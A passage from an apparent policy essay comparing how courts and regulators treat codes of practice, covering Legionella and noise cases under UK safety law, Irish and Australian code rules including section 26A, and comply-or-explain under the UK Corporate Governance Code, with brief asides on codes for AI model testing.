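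The code therefore counted against Faltec at sentencing, where section 17 does not apply. The Court of Appeal later cut the fine for the Legionella offences from £800,000 to £380,000. Tuckers Solicitors report that the court held that a 4 in 10,000 risk of death did not justify placing the case in the "high" category for risk of harm.

The outbreak at Barrow-in-Furness in 2002 involved much more basic neglect. An air-conditioning unit at Forum 28, a council-owned arts centre, blew contaminated droplets into a busy alleyway. The barrels that should have supplied it with biocide were empty. Seven people died and 180 fell ill, according to HSE's *The legionella outbreak in Barrow*. The council pleaded guilty to breaching section 3 of the 1974 Act and had to pay a £125,000 fine and £90,000 in costs. Gillian Beckingham, who ran the council's design services group, was acquitted of manslaughter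 by a jury but convicted of breaching her personal duty under section 7. SHP reports that she was fined £15,000.

In *The lessons of the Barrow LD outbreak*, published by Modern Building Services, an expert witness at Beckingham's retrial listed the council's main failings. The council had not formally put anyone in charge of its risk systems, had long failed to assess its water services, and had no comprehensive written scheme. It had also neglected training and managed its contractors inconsistently. An investigator could have compiled almost the same list by checking the council's work against the current L8.

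More recent cases are similar. Graham Butterworth, a 71-year-old prisoner at HMP Lincoln, died of Legionnaires' disease in December 2017. Amey Community Limited, which managed the prison's facilities, had not acted on a risk assessment from the previous year and had no written scheme. It had not kept the water at suitable temperatures or measured the temperatures in the two months before his death. It pleaded guilty, and in December 2024 magistrates fined it £600,000, according to HSE's *Company failed to manage legionella risk as prisoner dies*.

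JTF, a wholesaler in Stoke-on-Trent, was fined £1 million over a hot tub on display in its warehouse. BBC News' *Legionnaires' deaths* reports that two men died of Legionnaires' disease after the 2012 outbreak and twenty other people were affected. The prosecution argued that JTF should have maintained the area better and assessed the risk more thoroughly, according to SHP's *Stoke firm admits failings after hot tub display deaths*.

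All four organisations admitted the offences, so no court had to decide whether an alternative method satisfied section 17. This may be partly because HSE has little reason to prosecute an operator with complete logs and low counts. The cases show what happens to operators who neglect their systems, but they are much weaker evidence of how a court would treat the firm with the ionisation unit.

### Why the firm could prove its case

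The firm's task is easier because everyone agrees on the cause of the disease. The firm's treatment has to stop one type of bacteria from multiplying and reaching people's lungs. After an outbreak, investigators can also compare bacteria from a patient with bacteria from the building. *HSE Prosecutions Legionella 2025* (Rideout, 2025) reports that investigators at HMP Lincoln found the same species in the patient, his cell and a nearby shower block.

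The firm can also use the same measurement to judge heat and silver. A laboratory counts colonies the same way for both methods, so the court need not decide whether 0.02 mg of silver is equivalent to 50 °C. Rival AI model evaluations may have no such common measure. Counting bacteria is also far more informative than counting patients, because a badly run office might go years without a case.

Frequent testing lets the firm find a fault before anyone falls ill. Checking a tap takes a thermometer and a minute or two, and sending water to a laboratory does not interrupt work in the building. The firm can repeat the tests for as long as it uses the system, and each round adds to the evidence the firm could show a court.

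Finally, the numbers are meaningful because people have controlled Legionella for decades and investigated what happened when control failed. HSE's safety bulletin *Management of the risks from legionella within water systems* draws on a review of ten years of British outbreaks. For ionisation, though, HSE's minimum concentrations match the bottom of the range that equipment manufacturers generally recommend. Those manufacturers have a commercial interest, so a court would have good reason to give more weight to the bacterial counts from the firm's own taps.

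## The 1972 noise code and what happens when a code falls behind the science

Unlike the office with the ionisation unit, Mrs Baker's employers kept within the limit set by a code, but she still lost some of her hearing. She started work in a knitting factory at Sutton in Ashfield, Nottinghamshire, in 1971, when she was 15. For the next 18 years the noise there averaged about 85 or 86 decibels over the working day, below the limit of 90 in a government code published in 1972. Her claim for compensation ended with the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), in which five judges split three to two over whether her employers could rely on that limit.

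This was a civil case, so section 17 did not apply. The noise code was also never an approved code of practice. The Department of Employment published it two years before the 1974 Act created the power to approve codes under section 16. In 1981 HSE consulted on regulations and a draft approved code for noise, again with a limit of 90, but never brought them into force. Approval would probably not have helped Mrs Baker, because section 17 deals with people who depart from a code, and her case was about how far a code protects an employer that follows it.

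### Decibels and hearing loss

The decibel scale is logarithmic, and every extra 3 decibels doubles the energy of the sound. Noise at the code's limit of 90 therefore had

2^((90 − 86)/3) ≈ 2.5

times the energy of noise at 86, though a listener would hardly notice the difference. The unit in the case is dB(A), which gives more weight to the frequencies that human ears pick up best, and the figures are averages over an eight-hour day. Damage builds up over years. Some people are much more susceptible than others, and nobody can tell in advance who they are.

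The limit came from research by William Burns, a physiologist, and D. W. Robinson of the National Physical Laboratory. In 1970 they published a way to predict how much hearing a group of workers would lose at a given noise level. They suggested a limit no higher than 90 dB(A), but added that the right figure depended on how much risk people would accept. The committee that drafted the code adopted 90. It warned employers that the limit was not guaranteed to "remove all risk" and that they should treat it as a maximum, not a desirable level.

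The code gave no estimate of how many people would lose hearing at noise levels below 90 dB(A). Employers could have made one from tables that the National Physical Laboratory published in 1973, an international standard of 1975 or a British Standard of July 1976. Pretty Polly, another company in the case, cited figures from the international standard in an internal memo of December 1982. By those figures, 16 per cent of workers would have damaged hearing after 20 years at 90 dB(A), compared with 6 per cent at 85 and none at 80. After 40 years, the figures were 21 per cent at 90 and 10 per cent at 85.

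These numbers are uncertain because the memo did not define damage and there were few data below 90 dB(A). The trial judge heard that the National Physical Laboratory's tables tended to exaggerate the harm at those levels. The extra loss could also be small. In one expert's table, 30 years at 85 dB(A) added 3.5 decibels to the loss that the tenth of people with the worst hearing would have had without the noise.

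The code's drafters knew that noise below the limit might harm some people, so the code did not fall behind the science in the usual sense. Lord Clarke, one of the two dissenting judges, thought the science had "scarcely changed" since 1970, but that industry and the regulators had changed how much risk they were willing to disregard. Government advisers reviewed the limit in 1975 and kept it so that limited resources would go first to workers in the loudest places, but they wanted it reconsidered regularly.

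Pressure for a lower figure eventually came from Europe. In 1982 the European Commission proposed a limit of 85 dB(A), which industry disliked, and in 1984 it withdrew the proposal. A milder directive in 1986 required employers to make ear protectors available if noise was likely to exceed 85 dB(A), and workers to wear them above 90 dB(A). British regulations implementing the directive came into force on 1 January 1990, almost 18 years after the code.

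### How three courts decided the case

Mrs Baker brought one of seven test claims against four companies, and was the only claimant to prove that noise at work had damaged her hearing. The trial judge valued her slight hearing loss, and the noise's small contribution to her tinnitus, at £5,000. She claimed in negligence and under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. Each court had to decide when employers should have started protecting people who worked between 85 and 90 dB(A).

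| | Trial judge (2007) | Court of Appeal (2009) | Supreme Court (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: average employer | January 1990 | January 1988 | January 1990 |
| Negligence: Quantum, responsible for Mrs Baker's claim | January 1990 | Late 1983 | January 1990 |
| Negligence: Courtaulds and Pretty Polly | January 1985 | Late 1983 | January 1985 |
| Factories Act | Same dates as negligence | January 1978 | Same dates as negligence |

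The trial judge decided that a reasonable employer could treat 90 decibels as acceptable until a 1987 consultation paper made the terms of the new directive generally known. He then allowed two years for introducing ear protection. He therefore dated liability from 1990, which was after the period of Mrs Baker's claim, so she got nothing.

The Court of Appeal thought six to nine months was long enough. It also read the Factories Act much more strictly. If the noise in a workplace deafened someone, the place was unsafe, whatever people believed at the time. The employer's only defence was that protection had not been reasonably practicable, and the court thought official acceptance of a risk was irrelevant to that defence. It held that an employer could have worked out the risk from the British Standard by early 1977 and should have supplied protectors by January 1978. Mrs Baker won two-thirds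 of the £5,000, for the last 12 of her 18 years in the noise.

The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dates, and the claimant lost her award. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that courts must judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time. Breaching section 29 was also a crime, and he saw no sign that Parliament had meant to punish employers for falling short of a standard that responsible employers had not yet adopted.

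Lord Mance also doubted part of the usual test for what is reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had required at least a "substantial disproportion" between the cost of a precaution and the risk, which he called "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lord Kerr, dissenting, applied the gross disproportion test from *Edwards*. Lord Mance had already decided the case on other grounds, so his remark did not settle the point. HSE still uses gross disproportion.

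### When following a code is a defence

The majority started from a 1968 judgment, *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*, under which an employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops. Lord Dyson applied this to codes. He thought that following an official code would often be a defence to negligence, but might not be if, for example, heavy lobbying had lowered the code's standards, everyone involved had become fatalistic about the hazard, or the code had failed to keep up with technology and science. He thought none of these applied to the noise code, which an expert committee had prepared with care.

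There was plenty of evidence that employers treated 90 dB(A) as the limit. An acoustic engineer, Mr Bramer, testified that until the late 1980s he always advised clients to use that figure. Inspectors concentrated on the many workplaces that still exceeded it. In 1975 a factory inspector measured 89 dB(A) at Pretty Polly and made no recommendations.

The same evidence shows that employers treated 90 as a level below which they need do nothing, although the code's drafters had described it as the most noise a worker should endure. A government committee under Sir Alan Wilson had foreseen this in 1963, when it advised against legislating too early. It feared that minimum standards would "tend to suggest that compliance with these standards was all that was needed", even where quieter noise was a serious hazard. Mr Bramer agreed at the trial that he had been telling clients how to comply with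 the law and the code. They had not asked him how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers, and the trial judge held that, because of the code, they had no duty to ask.

Lord Kerr thought employers should have asked. The minister's foreword had called the code "a blueprint for action", and Lord Kerr replied that it was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". An employer that relied on the limit also had to take notice of the warning printed with it. From 1976, it could have estimated how many of its workers would lose hearing. The trial judge had found that cost or difficulty would not have justified a reasonable employer in refusing to provide voluntary ear protection below 90 decibels. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke would both have held employers liable in negligence from the late 1970s. On the Factories Act, Lord Clarke added that employers are better placed than workers to investigate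 risks and insure against them.

Lord Saville, who completed the majority, thought the dissents relied too much on hindsight. That is a fair criticism in the case of the ordinary employer, because a consultant or inspector would most likely have told it to work to 90 decibels. If courts had still held it liable, official limits would have been of little use to employers. But the majority's answer to the point about cost was weaker, because the workers at risk needed only ear protectors and the code's own warning gave employers a reason to offer them.

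*Factory fit*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that employers and insurers welcomed the judgment as a victory for common sense, but calls it unsatisfactory for both sides in some crucial respects.

### Employers that know more than the code

Two of the companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, could not rely on the code for as long as the others. Courtaulds had a noise committee and had opposed the Commission's 1982 proposal because of the expense, without claiming that noise between 85 and 90 dB(A) was harmless. In the first half of 1983 its lawyers and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for everyone working at those levels. Pretty Polly had its memo, and the trial judge found that by the beginning of 1983 both companies understood the risk well enough to act. He allowed them two years, so they were potentially liable from 1985.

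Guy Warwick, the smallest of the four companies, had fewer than 400 employees. No evidence suggested that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code, yet it got the later date of 1990. The judge admitted that it was unattractive to treat companies with safety departments more harshly than "those who wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this was unavoidable if liability depended on what each employer understood.

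Lord Mance saw no good reason to treat Courtaulds' and Pretty Polly's knowledge as special. He said they had discovered no new facts and had only taken a stricter view of facts available to everyone. In his view, the trial judge had in effect blamed them for "ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". He would have set Courtaulds' date at the end of 1988, a year earlier than the rest, but only because it had already surveyed the noise in its factories. Lord Dyson and Lord Saville disagreed with him about the companies' knowledge, so the 1985 date stood for both. Lord Dyson held that a company that had concluded the limit was no longer acceptable could not go on using it as a defence.

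A better-informed employer may therefore have to do more than a code requires, which could discourage companies from investigating their own hazards. The law reduces that temptation by also judging employers on what they ought to know, but Guy Warwick's case suggests that this standard may not require much when there is a clear official figure. The duty to do more is easier to justify when a company has test results that nobody else has seen. Even Lord Mance accepted that extra liability is appropriate if a company's resources or diligence produce "relevant fresh knowledge".

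### How HSE revises approved codes

Section 16 allows HSE to revise its approved codes but sets no timetable. The largest recent overhaul began with a government review of all safety regulation. Grayling (2011), in *Written Statements*, told Parliament that ministers had launched the review on 21 March 2011 under Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, and were publishing his report on 28 November. The review covered about 200 sets of regulations and HSE's approved codes.

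Löfstedt's terms of reference were to look for ways to reduce the burden on business while maintaining the progress made on safety. Brightmine's *Löfstedt* notes that he later stressed that "burden" was not his word. According to APSE (2012), an association of local councils, he found wide support for approved codes as a link between goal-setting law and guidance, though many people thought the codes could be better. The Law Society of Scotland's article on the review was more critical of the codes, which it said added complexity and paperwork. Löfstedt wanted HSE to complete the first phase of its review of the codes by June 2012.

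HSE opened a consultation that month on 30 of the codes. It proposed to revise, merge or withdraw 15 of them by the end of 2013, and to make minor or no changes to the other 15 by 2014, according to HRreview's *HSE opens consultation on revision of ACoPs*. It also wanted to limit codes to 32 pages in all but exceptional cases. HSE proposed withdrawing the code on the management regulations, and did so in 2013. SHP's *Management Regs ACoP up for withdrawal in streamlining proposals* reports that HSE expected the replacement guidance to be much more specific and to help smaller businesses in particular.

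New drafts of other codes followed. In June 2013 HSE consulted on the codes for explosive atmospheres, hazardous substances and Legionella, according to HSM's *Views sought on latest ACoP revisions* (2013). In August it consulted on merging its two asbestos codes, as RHSS Ltd's *HSE consults on merged asbestos ACoPs* (2013) reported.

Codes can go a long time between such overhauls. HSE's 2013 edition of the Legionella code is still current. A consultation on asbestos law and guidance closed on 9 January 2026, according to UKATA, an asbestos training body, more than twelve years after the consultation on merging the asbestos codes. The management code had lasted more than 20 years. A ten-year gap may do little harm in a code on something like appointing a responsible person, but it would be far too long for a code on AI model tests, which can go out of date within months.

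Redrafting a code carries a different risk, that people may think the legal standard has changed. During the 2012 consultation HSE promised that no change to the codes would alter anyone's legal responsibilities. This was true of the duties, but section 17 no longer covers text that HSE withdraws or moves into guidance. SHP's *Löfstedt welcomes progress on reforms but urges more EU engagement* reports that Löfstedt also urged care so that people would not think removing a code diluted the law.

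HSE itself has confused the two kinds of text. When it reissued its book on consulting workers in October 2014, it wrongly labelled three paragraphs of guidance as approved code. HSE corrected the online version on 27 February 2015, according to *Consulting workers on health and safety* (HSE, 2012). During those four months, an employer reading the paragraphs would have thought that a court could hold a departure from them against it under section 17.

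## Ireland and Australia, from admissible evidence to a duty to match the code

Ireland and Australia also give employers general safety duties and support them with codes of practice. In Ireland, and under the model law that most of Australia has adopted, courts weigh a code as evidence. Queensland and New South Wales have gone further and made it an offence to give workers less protection than an approved code would, which is stricter than the British rule.

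Suppose a firm repairs warehouse roofs. An approved code calls for guard rails along every open edge, but the firm has its crew wear harnesses clipped to a steel cable across the roof. The owner thinks this is as safe as rails and much quicker to set up. Nobody has fallen, but an inspector sees the crew at work and the regulator prosecutes the firm.

### Ireland treats the code as evidence

Section 60 of Ireland's main workplace safety statute, the *Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005*, lets the regulator, with a minister's consent, write codes or approve codes written by other bodies. Under section 61, as it appears in the Law Reform Commission's updated edition of the Act, a code "shall be admissible in evidence" in a criminal trial if it seems to the court to give practical guidance on the requirement in question. Proof that the defendant complied with the code or failed to observe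 it is also admissible.

Section 61 does not shift the burden of proof. The court can read the code's paragraph on guard rails, hear that the firm had none, and still decide that the harnesses were good enough. A firm that did put up rails could use that in its defence, but the court would not have to acquit it. Section 17 of the British Act, by contrast, mentions only departures from a code.

The previous Irish statute, the *Safety, Health and Welfare At Work Act, 1989*, stated that failing to observe a code "shall not of itself" make anyone liable. Section 61 lacks those words, but their absence is only weak support for arguing that codes now have more force, because section 61 still treats the failure only as evidence that the defendant contravened something else.

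Section 81 of the 2005 Act does shift the burden of proof, whether or not a code exists. Like section 40 of the British Act, it makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The roofing firm would have to prove this about doing more than using harnesses, and the code would weaken its case as evidence that firms can put up rails.

An Irish prosecutor still has to establish a breach before relying on the reverse burden. An unsupported trench collapsed and killed a worker employed by the building contractor PJ Carey. According to the case summary in vLex's *DPP v P.J. Carey (Contractors) Ltd*, the prosecution called no expert and relied on the 1989 version of section 81 and the argument that such an accident is itself evidence of fault. The jury convicted the firm. *Defending a health safety prosecution a lighter burden*, a note on the 2011 appeal by the law firm Mason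 Hayes & Curran, welcomes the appeal decision for limiting the reverse burden, since a death does not by itself prove the breach. A relevant code would help a prosecutor who calls no expert, because the court could read an official description of the missing precaution.

### The Australian model law

Australian governments drafted a single model safety law for each state and territory to enact. Queensland's version came into force on 2 January 2012. By 2017 only Victoria and Western Australia had not adopted the model, according to *Best Practice Review of Workplace Health and Safety Queensland* (Lyons, 2017), a report for Queensland's industrial relations minister.

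The model law defines what is reasonably practicable, while the British Act leaves the definition to the courts. Under section 18 of the Queensland Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, a court weighs how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. It also considers what the firm knew or ought to have known about the risk and the ways of controlling it, and whether those ways were available and suitable. The court considers cost last, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

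Section 275 makes approved codes evidence on these points. SafeWork NSW, the regulator in New South Wales, says in its list of *Codes of practice* that courts may use a code to establish what people know about a danger and how to assess and control it, and then to decide what was reasonably practicable. The roofing firm would struggle to claim that it didn't know about guard rails. But it could bring evidence that its cable protected the crew at least as well, and Lyons thought that allowing other methods in this way left room for innovation.

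Under the model law, the prosecution must prove that the firm failed to do what was reasonably practicable. Queensland and New South Wales had previously required the defendant to prove a defence, but their duties were absolute apart from those defences. The national review that designed the model law limited the duty to what is reasonably practicable and, for that reason, put the burden of proof back on the prosecution. Employers had strongly opposed putting the burden on the defendant, and unions strongly supported it. The review's reasoning is a fair compromise between them, but it isn't the only workable one, since Britain and Ireland limit the duty in the same way and still make the accused prove that it did what was reasonably practicable.

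### Why Queensland changed its law

In 2016 two workers were crushed to death at Eagle Farm, and four people died on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park. Safety Solutions (2017), a trade publication, reports that these deaths prompted the state government to appoint Tim Lyons to review its safety laws and how the regulator enforced them.

One dispute he had to consider was about codes. Under Queensland's 1995 Act, where a code set out a way of managing a risk, a business could meet its duty only by following it or by using another method that gave "the same level of protection". A business that chose its own method also had to take reasonable precautions and exercise proper diligence. An inspector who found that a business was using neither the code's method nor an equally protective one could issue an improvement notice for that alone.

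The model law took this power away. An inspector now had to find a breach of the Act or the regulations before directing a firm to follow a code. On the warehouse roof, that might be a breach of section 78 of the state's regulations, on managing the risk of falls. The firm had to obey a direction to follow the falls code, but the inspector did not have to give one. Lyons called this process "somewhat more convoluted" than the old one.

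The building unions thought the change had weakened the codes and were pressing the government to turn parts of them into regulations. Master Builders Queensland, an employers' association, replied that section 275 was enough if inspectors and industry used it properly, and that there was no "overwhelming gap in the law". It did want the question settled, because it thought rewriting the codes and regulations would cause unnecessary upheaval.

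Lyons mostly agreed with the unions. He recommended reviewing every code every five years and restoring the 1995 rule, partly so that the government would not need to move the codes into regulations. He also saw a case for restoring the reverse burden of proof, but thought Queensland would find it difficult to do this alone and left it to a national review in 2018. The government accepted all 58 of his recommendations, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Best practice review of Workplace Health and Safety Queensland*.

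He showed that inspectors had lost a simple way to enforce the codes, but not that workers were less safe as a result. He also found that enforcement was weak partly because new audits of inspectors' decisions had made many of them reluctant to issue notices, and partly because the regulator had put too much effort into advice and education.

### A duty to do at least as well as the code

Queensland's new rule, section 26A, took effect on 1 July 2018. Master Builders Queensland's guide for builders, *Work Health and Safety Act*, now tells them to follow the relevant code or choose a method that gives "equal or better protection". In Queensland's Act, section 26A is one of the safety duties and comes just before the offences of failing to comply with such a duty, so a business can commit an offence by breaching section 26A itself.

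Accounts of the Queensland rule differ on what counts as an alternative. The Queensland Teachers' Union's *WHS codes of practice* describes the alternative as following "a technical or industry standard" that is at least as good as the code. By that description, a method the roofing firm invented itself might not qualify, however safe it was. The builders' guide does not limit alternatives to such standards.

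New South Wales modelled its rule on Queensland's, as the law firm Maddocks (2025) notes, and its wording clearly covers a firm's own method. The NSW Parliament's *Industrial Relations and Other Legislation Amendment (Workplace Protections) Bill 2025* requires a business to "comply with the code" or to manage its risks in a different way that provides a standard of health and safety "equivalent to or higher than the standard required under the code".

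The NSW Government's *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) set 1 July 2026 as the start date for this requirement, almost a year after the bill received assent on 3 July 2025. Some businesses may have thought it applied sooner, because Baker McKenzie's *Australia NSW WHS codes of practice now legally binding on PCBUs* (2025) described compliance with the codes as already mandatory in August 2025. ("PCBU", for a person conducting a business or undertaking, is the model law's term for employers and other businesses.)

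Both states judge a method against the code, whereas under section 17 it is judged against the underlying legal duty. Under section 26A, using a method less effective than the code's is a breach. These two states require something close to the "equally effective" test that some British advisers wrongly attribute to section 17.

The difference matters most when a code requires more than is reasonably practicable, as a requirement for rails might on a small, awkward roof. Under the model law, as in Britain, a firm could argue that the rails were not reasonably practicable. The New South Wales version of section 26A makes no allowance for what is reasonably practicable, and Master Builders Queensland mentions that standard only for work that no code covers. Without that argument, the firm would need the code itself to make an exception for such roofs.

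A firm that matches an out-of-date code satisfies section 26A but, as in Britain, may still breach its general duty. At least 17 of the codes on SafeWork NSW's list are dated 2026, including one on commercial and industrial roofs, but the general code on falls dates from August 2019.

Some of the older wording may also cause trouble. SafeWork NSW now tells businesses that "should" in a code marks the standard they have to meet or equal. The 2019 falls code was written as evidence for courts to weigh, and it might have been worded differently had it been known that every "should" would become part of a duty.

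### Who must prove that the harness is good enough

The New South Wales text does not specify who must prove that an alternative is equivalent. If equivalence is part of the offence, the prosecution must prove that the firm departed from the code and that its alternative was worse. A prosecutor could argue that using an equivalent alternative is an exception to following the code, so the firm must prove equivalence.

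Advisers tend to assume that the firm has to prove its controls are adequate. Lockton's *Enforceable Codes of Practice*, an insurance broker's guide, tells businesses that they must follow the code or "demonstrate" that their own controls are at least as good. That is sensible advice for dealing with an inspector, but it does not settle who has the burden of proof in court.

This could decide the case against the roofing firm. Suppose the experts disagree about the harnesses and the court cannot tell who is right:

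| Law | What the prosecution must prove | What the firm must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's 2005 Act | That the roof work put the crew at risk | That it was not reasonably practicable to do more | Conviction |
| Australian model law | That the firm could reasonably have done more | Nothing, though it would be wise to bring evidence | Acquittal |
| Section 26A, if equivalence is part of the offence | That the firm departed from the code and its method was worse | Nothing, though it would be wise to bring evidence | Acquittal |
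| Section 26A, if equivalence is an exception | That the firm departed from the code | That its method was at least as good | Conviction |

Section 26A is therefore stricter than Irish law only in some respects. It allows the firm fewer arguments, but a firm that does not have to prove them could win a case it would have lost in Ireland.

Whoever has the burden, the court first needs to know how much protection the code's method would have given. A code that calls for guard rails is unlikely to state what share of falls they prevent. Suppose the experts agree on 97 per cent. Tests show that the harness stops 99 per cent of falls when a worker is clipped to the cable, but records from the firm's sites show that its workers are clipped on only 95 per cent of the time. If falls are equally likely either way, the harness stops

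0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94,

or 94 per cent of them. The firm has the better equipment but the worse method. To match the rails, its crew would have to clip on about 98 per cent of the time.

These figures are invented, but a real firm would need similar ones. A large contractor could collect them across hundreds of roofs, while a firm with six workers would probably find it cheaper to put up the rails. Section 26A could make small firms follow the code in practice, although it offers them a choice. That is a loss if a small firm's own method is better. But many small firms would have followed the code anyway, because it saves them from working out their own method.

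### What the new duty has changed

Section 26A probably makes more difference to notices than to prosecutions. An inspector in New South Wales can now tell the roofing firm that it has breached the duty to match the code, without first finding another breach. But prosecutors could already use the code as evidence in court. The law firm briefing *NSW approved safety codes of practice are now mandatory*, from Mallesons, explains that the regulator regularly used codes to show that a business had failed to take reasonably practicable steps. This supports the Master Builders' view that section 275 left no major gap, at least in prosecutions.

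Lockton correctly points out that the regulator does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. This changes little, because the general duty in section 19 is also a duty to keep people safe, which a firm can breach without anyone being hurt.

Queensland has had its rule for eight years, but no leading case appears to explain how a court should compare a firm's method with a code. A rise in the number of notices since 2018 would not show that the rule had worked, because Lyons also recommended more inspectors and a shift from advice to enforcement. Either could have increased the number of notices even if the status of the codes had not changed. In New South Wales the duty is only three months old.

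Unions may bring some of the test cases there. Under the bill as the lower house passed it, if the regulator had declined to prosecute, a union with members involved could do so after consulting the regulator. The court could then direct part of any fine to the union. If that remains the law, the roofing firm would need evidence good enough to withstand a union's prosecution, even if it had persuaded the inspector.

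## The UK Corporate Governance Code and explanations to shareholders

The UK Corporate Governance Code works by comply or explain. A company listed in London can depart from the Code without having to meet an equivalent standard, whereas a roofing firm in Queensland that departs from a safety code must still meet a standard at least as high. Comply or explain has been in use for more than thirty years, so there is a fair amount of evidence about what companies write in their explanations and whether shareholders read them.

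### Cadbury and the listing rule

The Cadbury Committee published the first version of the Code in 1992. The Committee defined corporate governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled", and thought the shareholders' role was to appoint the directors and auditors and satisfy themselves that the company had a suitable governance structure. On that view, shareholders are the natural audience for a company's reasons for departing from the Code.

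The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees governance reporting, now publishes the Code. The current edition, *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), contains broad principles and more detailed provisions. The Financial Conduct Authority's Listing Rules require a company to describe how it has applied the principles. A company may depart from a provision, but rule 6.6.6(6) requires it to disclose the departure and the reasons, according to *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

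### A chair in her tenth year

Under Provision 19, a chair should leave within nine years of first joining the board, including any years before becoming chair. The limit exists because long service may weaken a director's independence from the managers she is supposed to challenge.

Suppose a listed company's chair joined the board in May 2017 and became chair in 2022. She reached the nine-year limit in May 2026, but the company is buying a rival and the board wants her to stay until 2028. Provision 19 allows a limited extension with a clear explanation, particularly if the chair was already a non-executive director (one with no management job at the company) when she became chair. The company therefore has to explain the extra two years whether it calls them an extension or a departure from the Code.

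The explanation goes in the annual report. It should give the background, the reasons for keeping her, the effect of keeping her, and when the company expects to conform. The company might write that she has led the negotiations, that another director is running the search for her successor, and that she will step down at the annual meeting in 2028.

Shareholders who find the explanation weak can then object. Large investors may raise the matter with the company, and the Code encourages both sides to talk. The Code also calls for every director to stand for re-election each year, so shareholders can vote against a director. If 24 per cent of votes are cast against her, she keeps her seat because a majority supported her. But under Provision 4, if 20 per cent or more are cast against her, the company should announce how it will consult shareholders, report back within six months and publish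 a final summary in its next annual report. Provision 4 is itself comply or explain, so the company could depart from it and explain why.

Investors who are still unhappy can vote against the chair again or sell their shares. Employees and customers have no vote unless they own shares. No court has to decide whether the company was better off keeping her for a tenth year.

### What companies write

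*Corporate Governance in the UK*, by the London School of Economics economists Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), examines how companies used this freedom. The economists studied the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies, from December 1998 to June 2004, when a version of the code called the Combined Code was in force. They checked eight provisions, on matters such as separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. Companies had complied in 8,712 of the 10,288 cases, or 85 per cent.

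Average compliance rose from 77 per cent at the start to 91 per cent at the end. One of the largest rises, from 35 to 80 per cent, was for the Combined Code's provision that executives' contracts should last a year or less, which was stricter than the three years allowed under Cadbury. The share of companies complying with all eight provisions rose from under 10 per cent in 1998 to 56 per cent by 2004.

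The economists then sorted the other 1,576 cases by the quality of the explanation. In 17 per cent, the company gave no explanation, although the Code required one. Many of the explanations given could have come from any company. Rentokil Initial, for example, said its long service contracts were "in the best interests of the company". The economists counted an explanation as specific only if it contained facts about the company that someone could verify. BBA met this standard in 1998 when it explained that it had not yet chosen a senior independent director because it had appointed three new non-executives within a year and wanted the board to settle first.

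For most provisions, about two departures in ten came with a specific explanation, six with a general one and two with none. The economists admit that the sorting was partly subjective. It was also generous, because they did not ask whether a specific explanation made business sense. When they checked the facts behind the explanations, they found some that were inaccurate. Fewer than two departures in ten could have had a good reason behind them, though some companies may have had good reasons they never wrote down.

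Specific explanations became more common after 2001, around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but individual companies seldom improved theirs. Most repeated the same one each year until they complied, and those with poor explanations switched to compliance faster. If companies were adjusting their governance to their circumstances, some should have stopped complying and given a good reason. The economists found one company that did so for a reason that wasn't temporary.

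### Whether shareholders read it

The study also compared share returns. A portfolio of companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations returned 5 per cent a year more than a portfolio of companies that departed from the Code with a general explanation or none. When the economists compared companies of similar size and similar market value relative to their accounts, the gap was more than 12 per cent. Companies that departed from the Code but gave specific explanations did about as well as those that complied.

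A gap of 12 per cent a year is suspiciously large. The economists did not allow for momentum, the tendency of shares that have been rising to keep rising, and they concede that it probably differed between the groups. Even if the gap is real, it does not show that better explanations make a company more valuable, because well-run companies may also explain themselves better. The economists conclude instead that investors were not paying attention. If many of them had used the explanations to choose shares, their trading would have narrowed the gap.

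The supermarket chain Morrison is stronger evidence of this. It departed from six of the eight provisions, had no non-executive directors, and explained this badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, soon followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. Over the year to July 2005, its shares did nearly 40 per cent worse than the FTSE 100 index. The shareholders had the power to change the board all along, but they used it only after losing money, and then to get compliance rather than a better explanation.

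Their neglect may have been rational. Suppose challenging a weak board would raise the value of a £1 billion company by 0.1 per cent, or £1 million. A fund that owns 1 per cent of the shares would gain £10,000, which might not cover the staff time. It would gain the same amount if another investor did the work.

Investors can share some of that work. The Investment Association, a trade body for fund managers, rates companies for its members, and a "red top" marks a severe breach of its guidelines. Travers Smith's *Quarterly Listed Company Update* (2026) reports that companies will get one if they allow online attendance at shareholder meetings without adopting certain safeguards, or without asking shareholders to approve the arrangement again every three years. Investors can use such a rating with little effort, but it also gives companies a reason to focus on avoiding a red top instead of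 writing a good explanation. In 2005 the chairman of Informa, a listed company, complained to the Financial Times that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations.

### The FRC's latest figures

The FRC now reviews the annual reports of 100 companies each year. In its November 2026 review, 39 companies had departed from at least one provision, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026). The figure was 25 in 2025 and 28 in 2024. The most common departures included keeping a chair beyond nine years and not separating the roles of chair and chief executive.

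The FRC considers 39 per cent broadly consistent with a longer-term average of about a third, which is plausible because with a random sample of 100 the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The rise could also mean that companies have become more candid or that governance has got worse, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

HSF Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) adds that almost all the companies clearly identified the provision they had not followed, but the FRC still thought their explanations could improve. The FRC has had this complaint for years. The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed* describes an earlier review that found many examples of generic language and few companies reporting consistently well. A company can name the provision and still give a reason as empty as Rentokil's.

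### Flexibility and box-ticking

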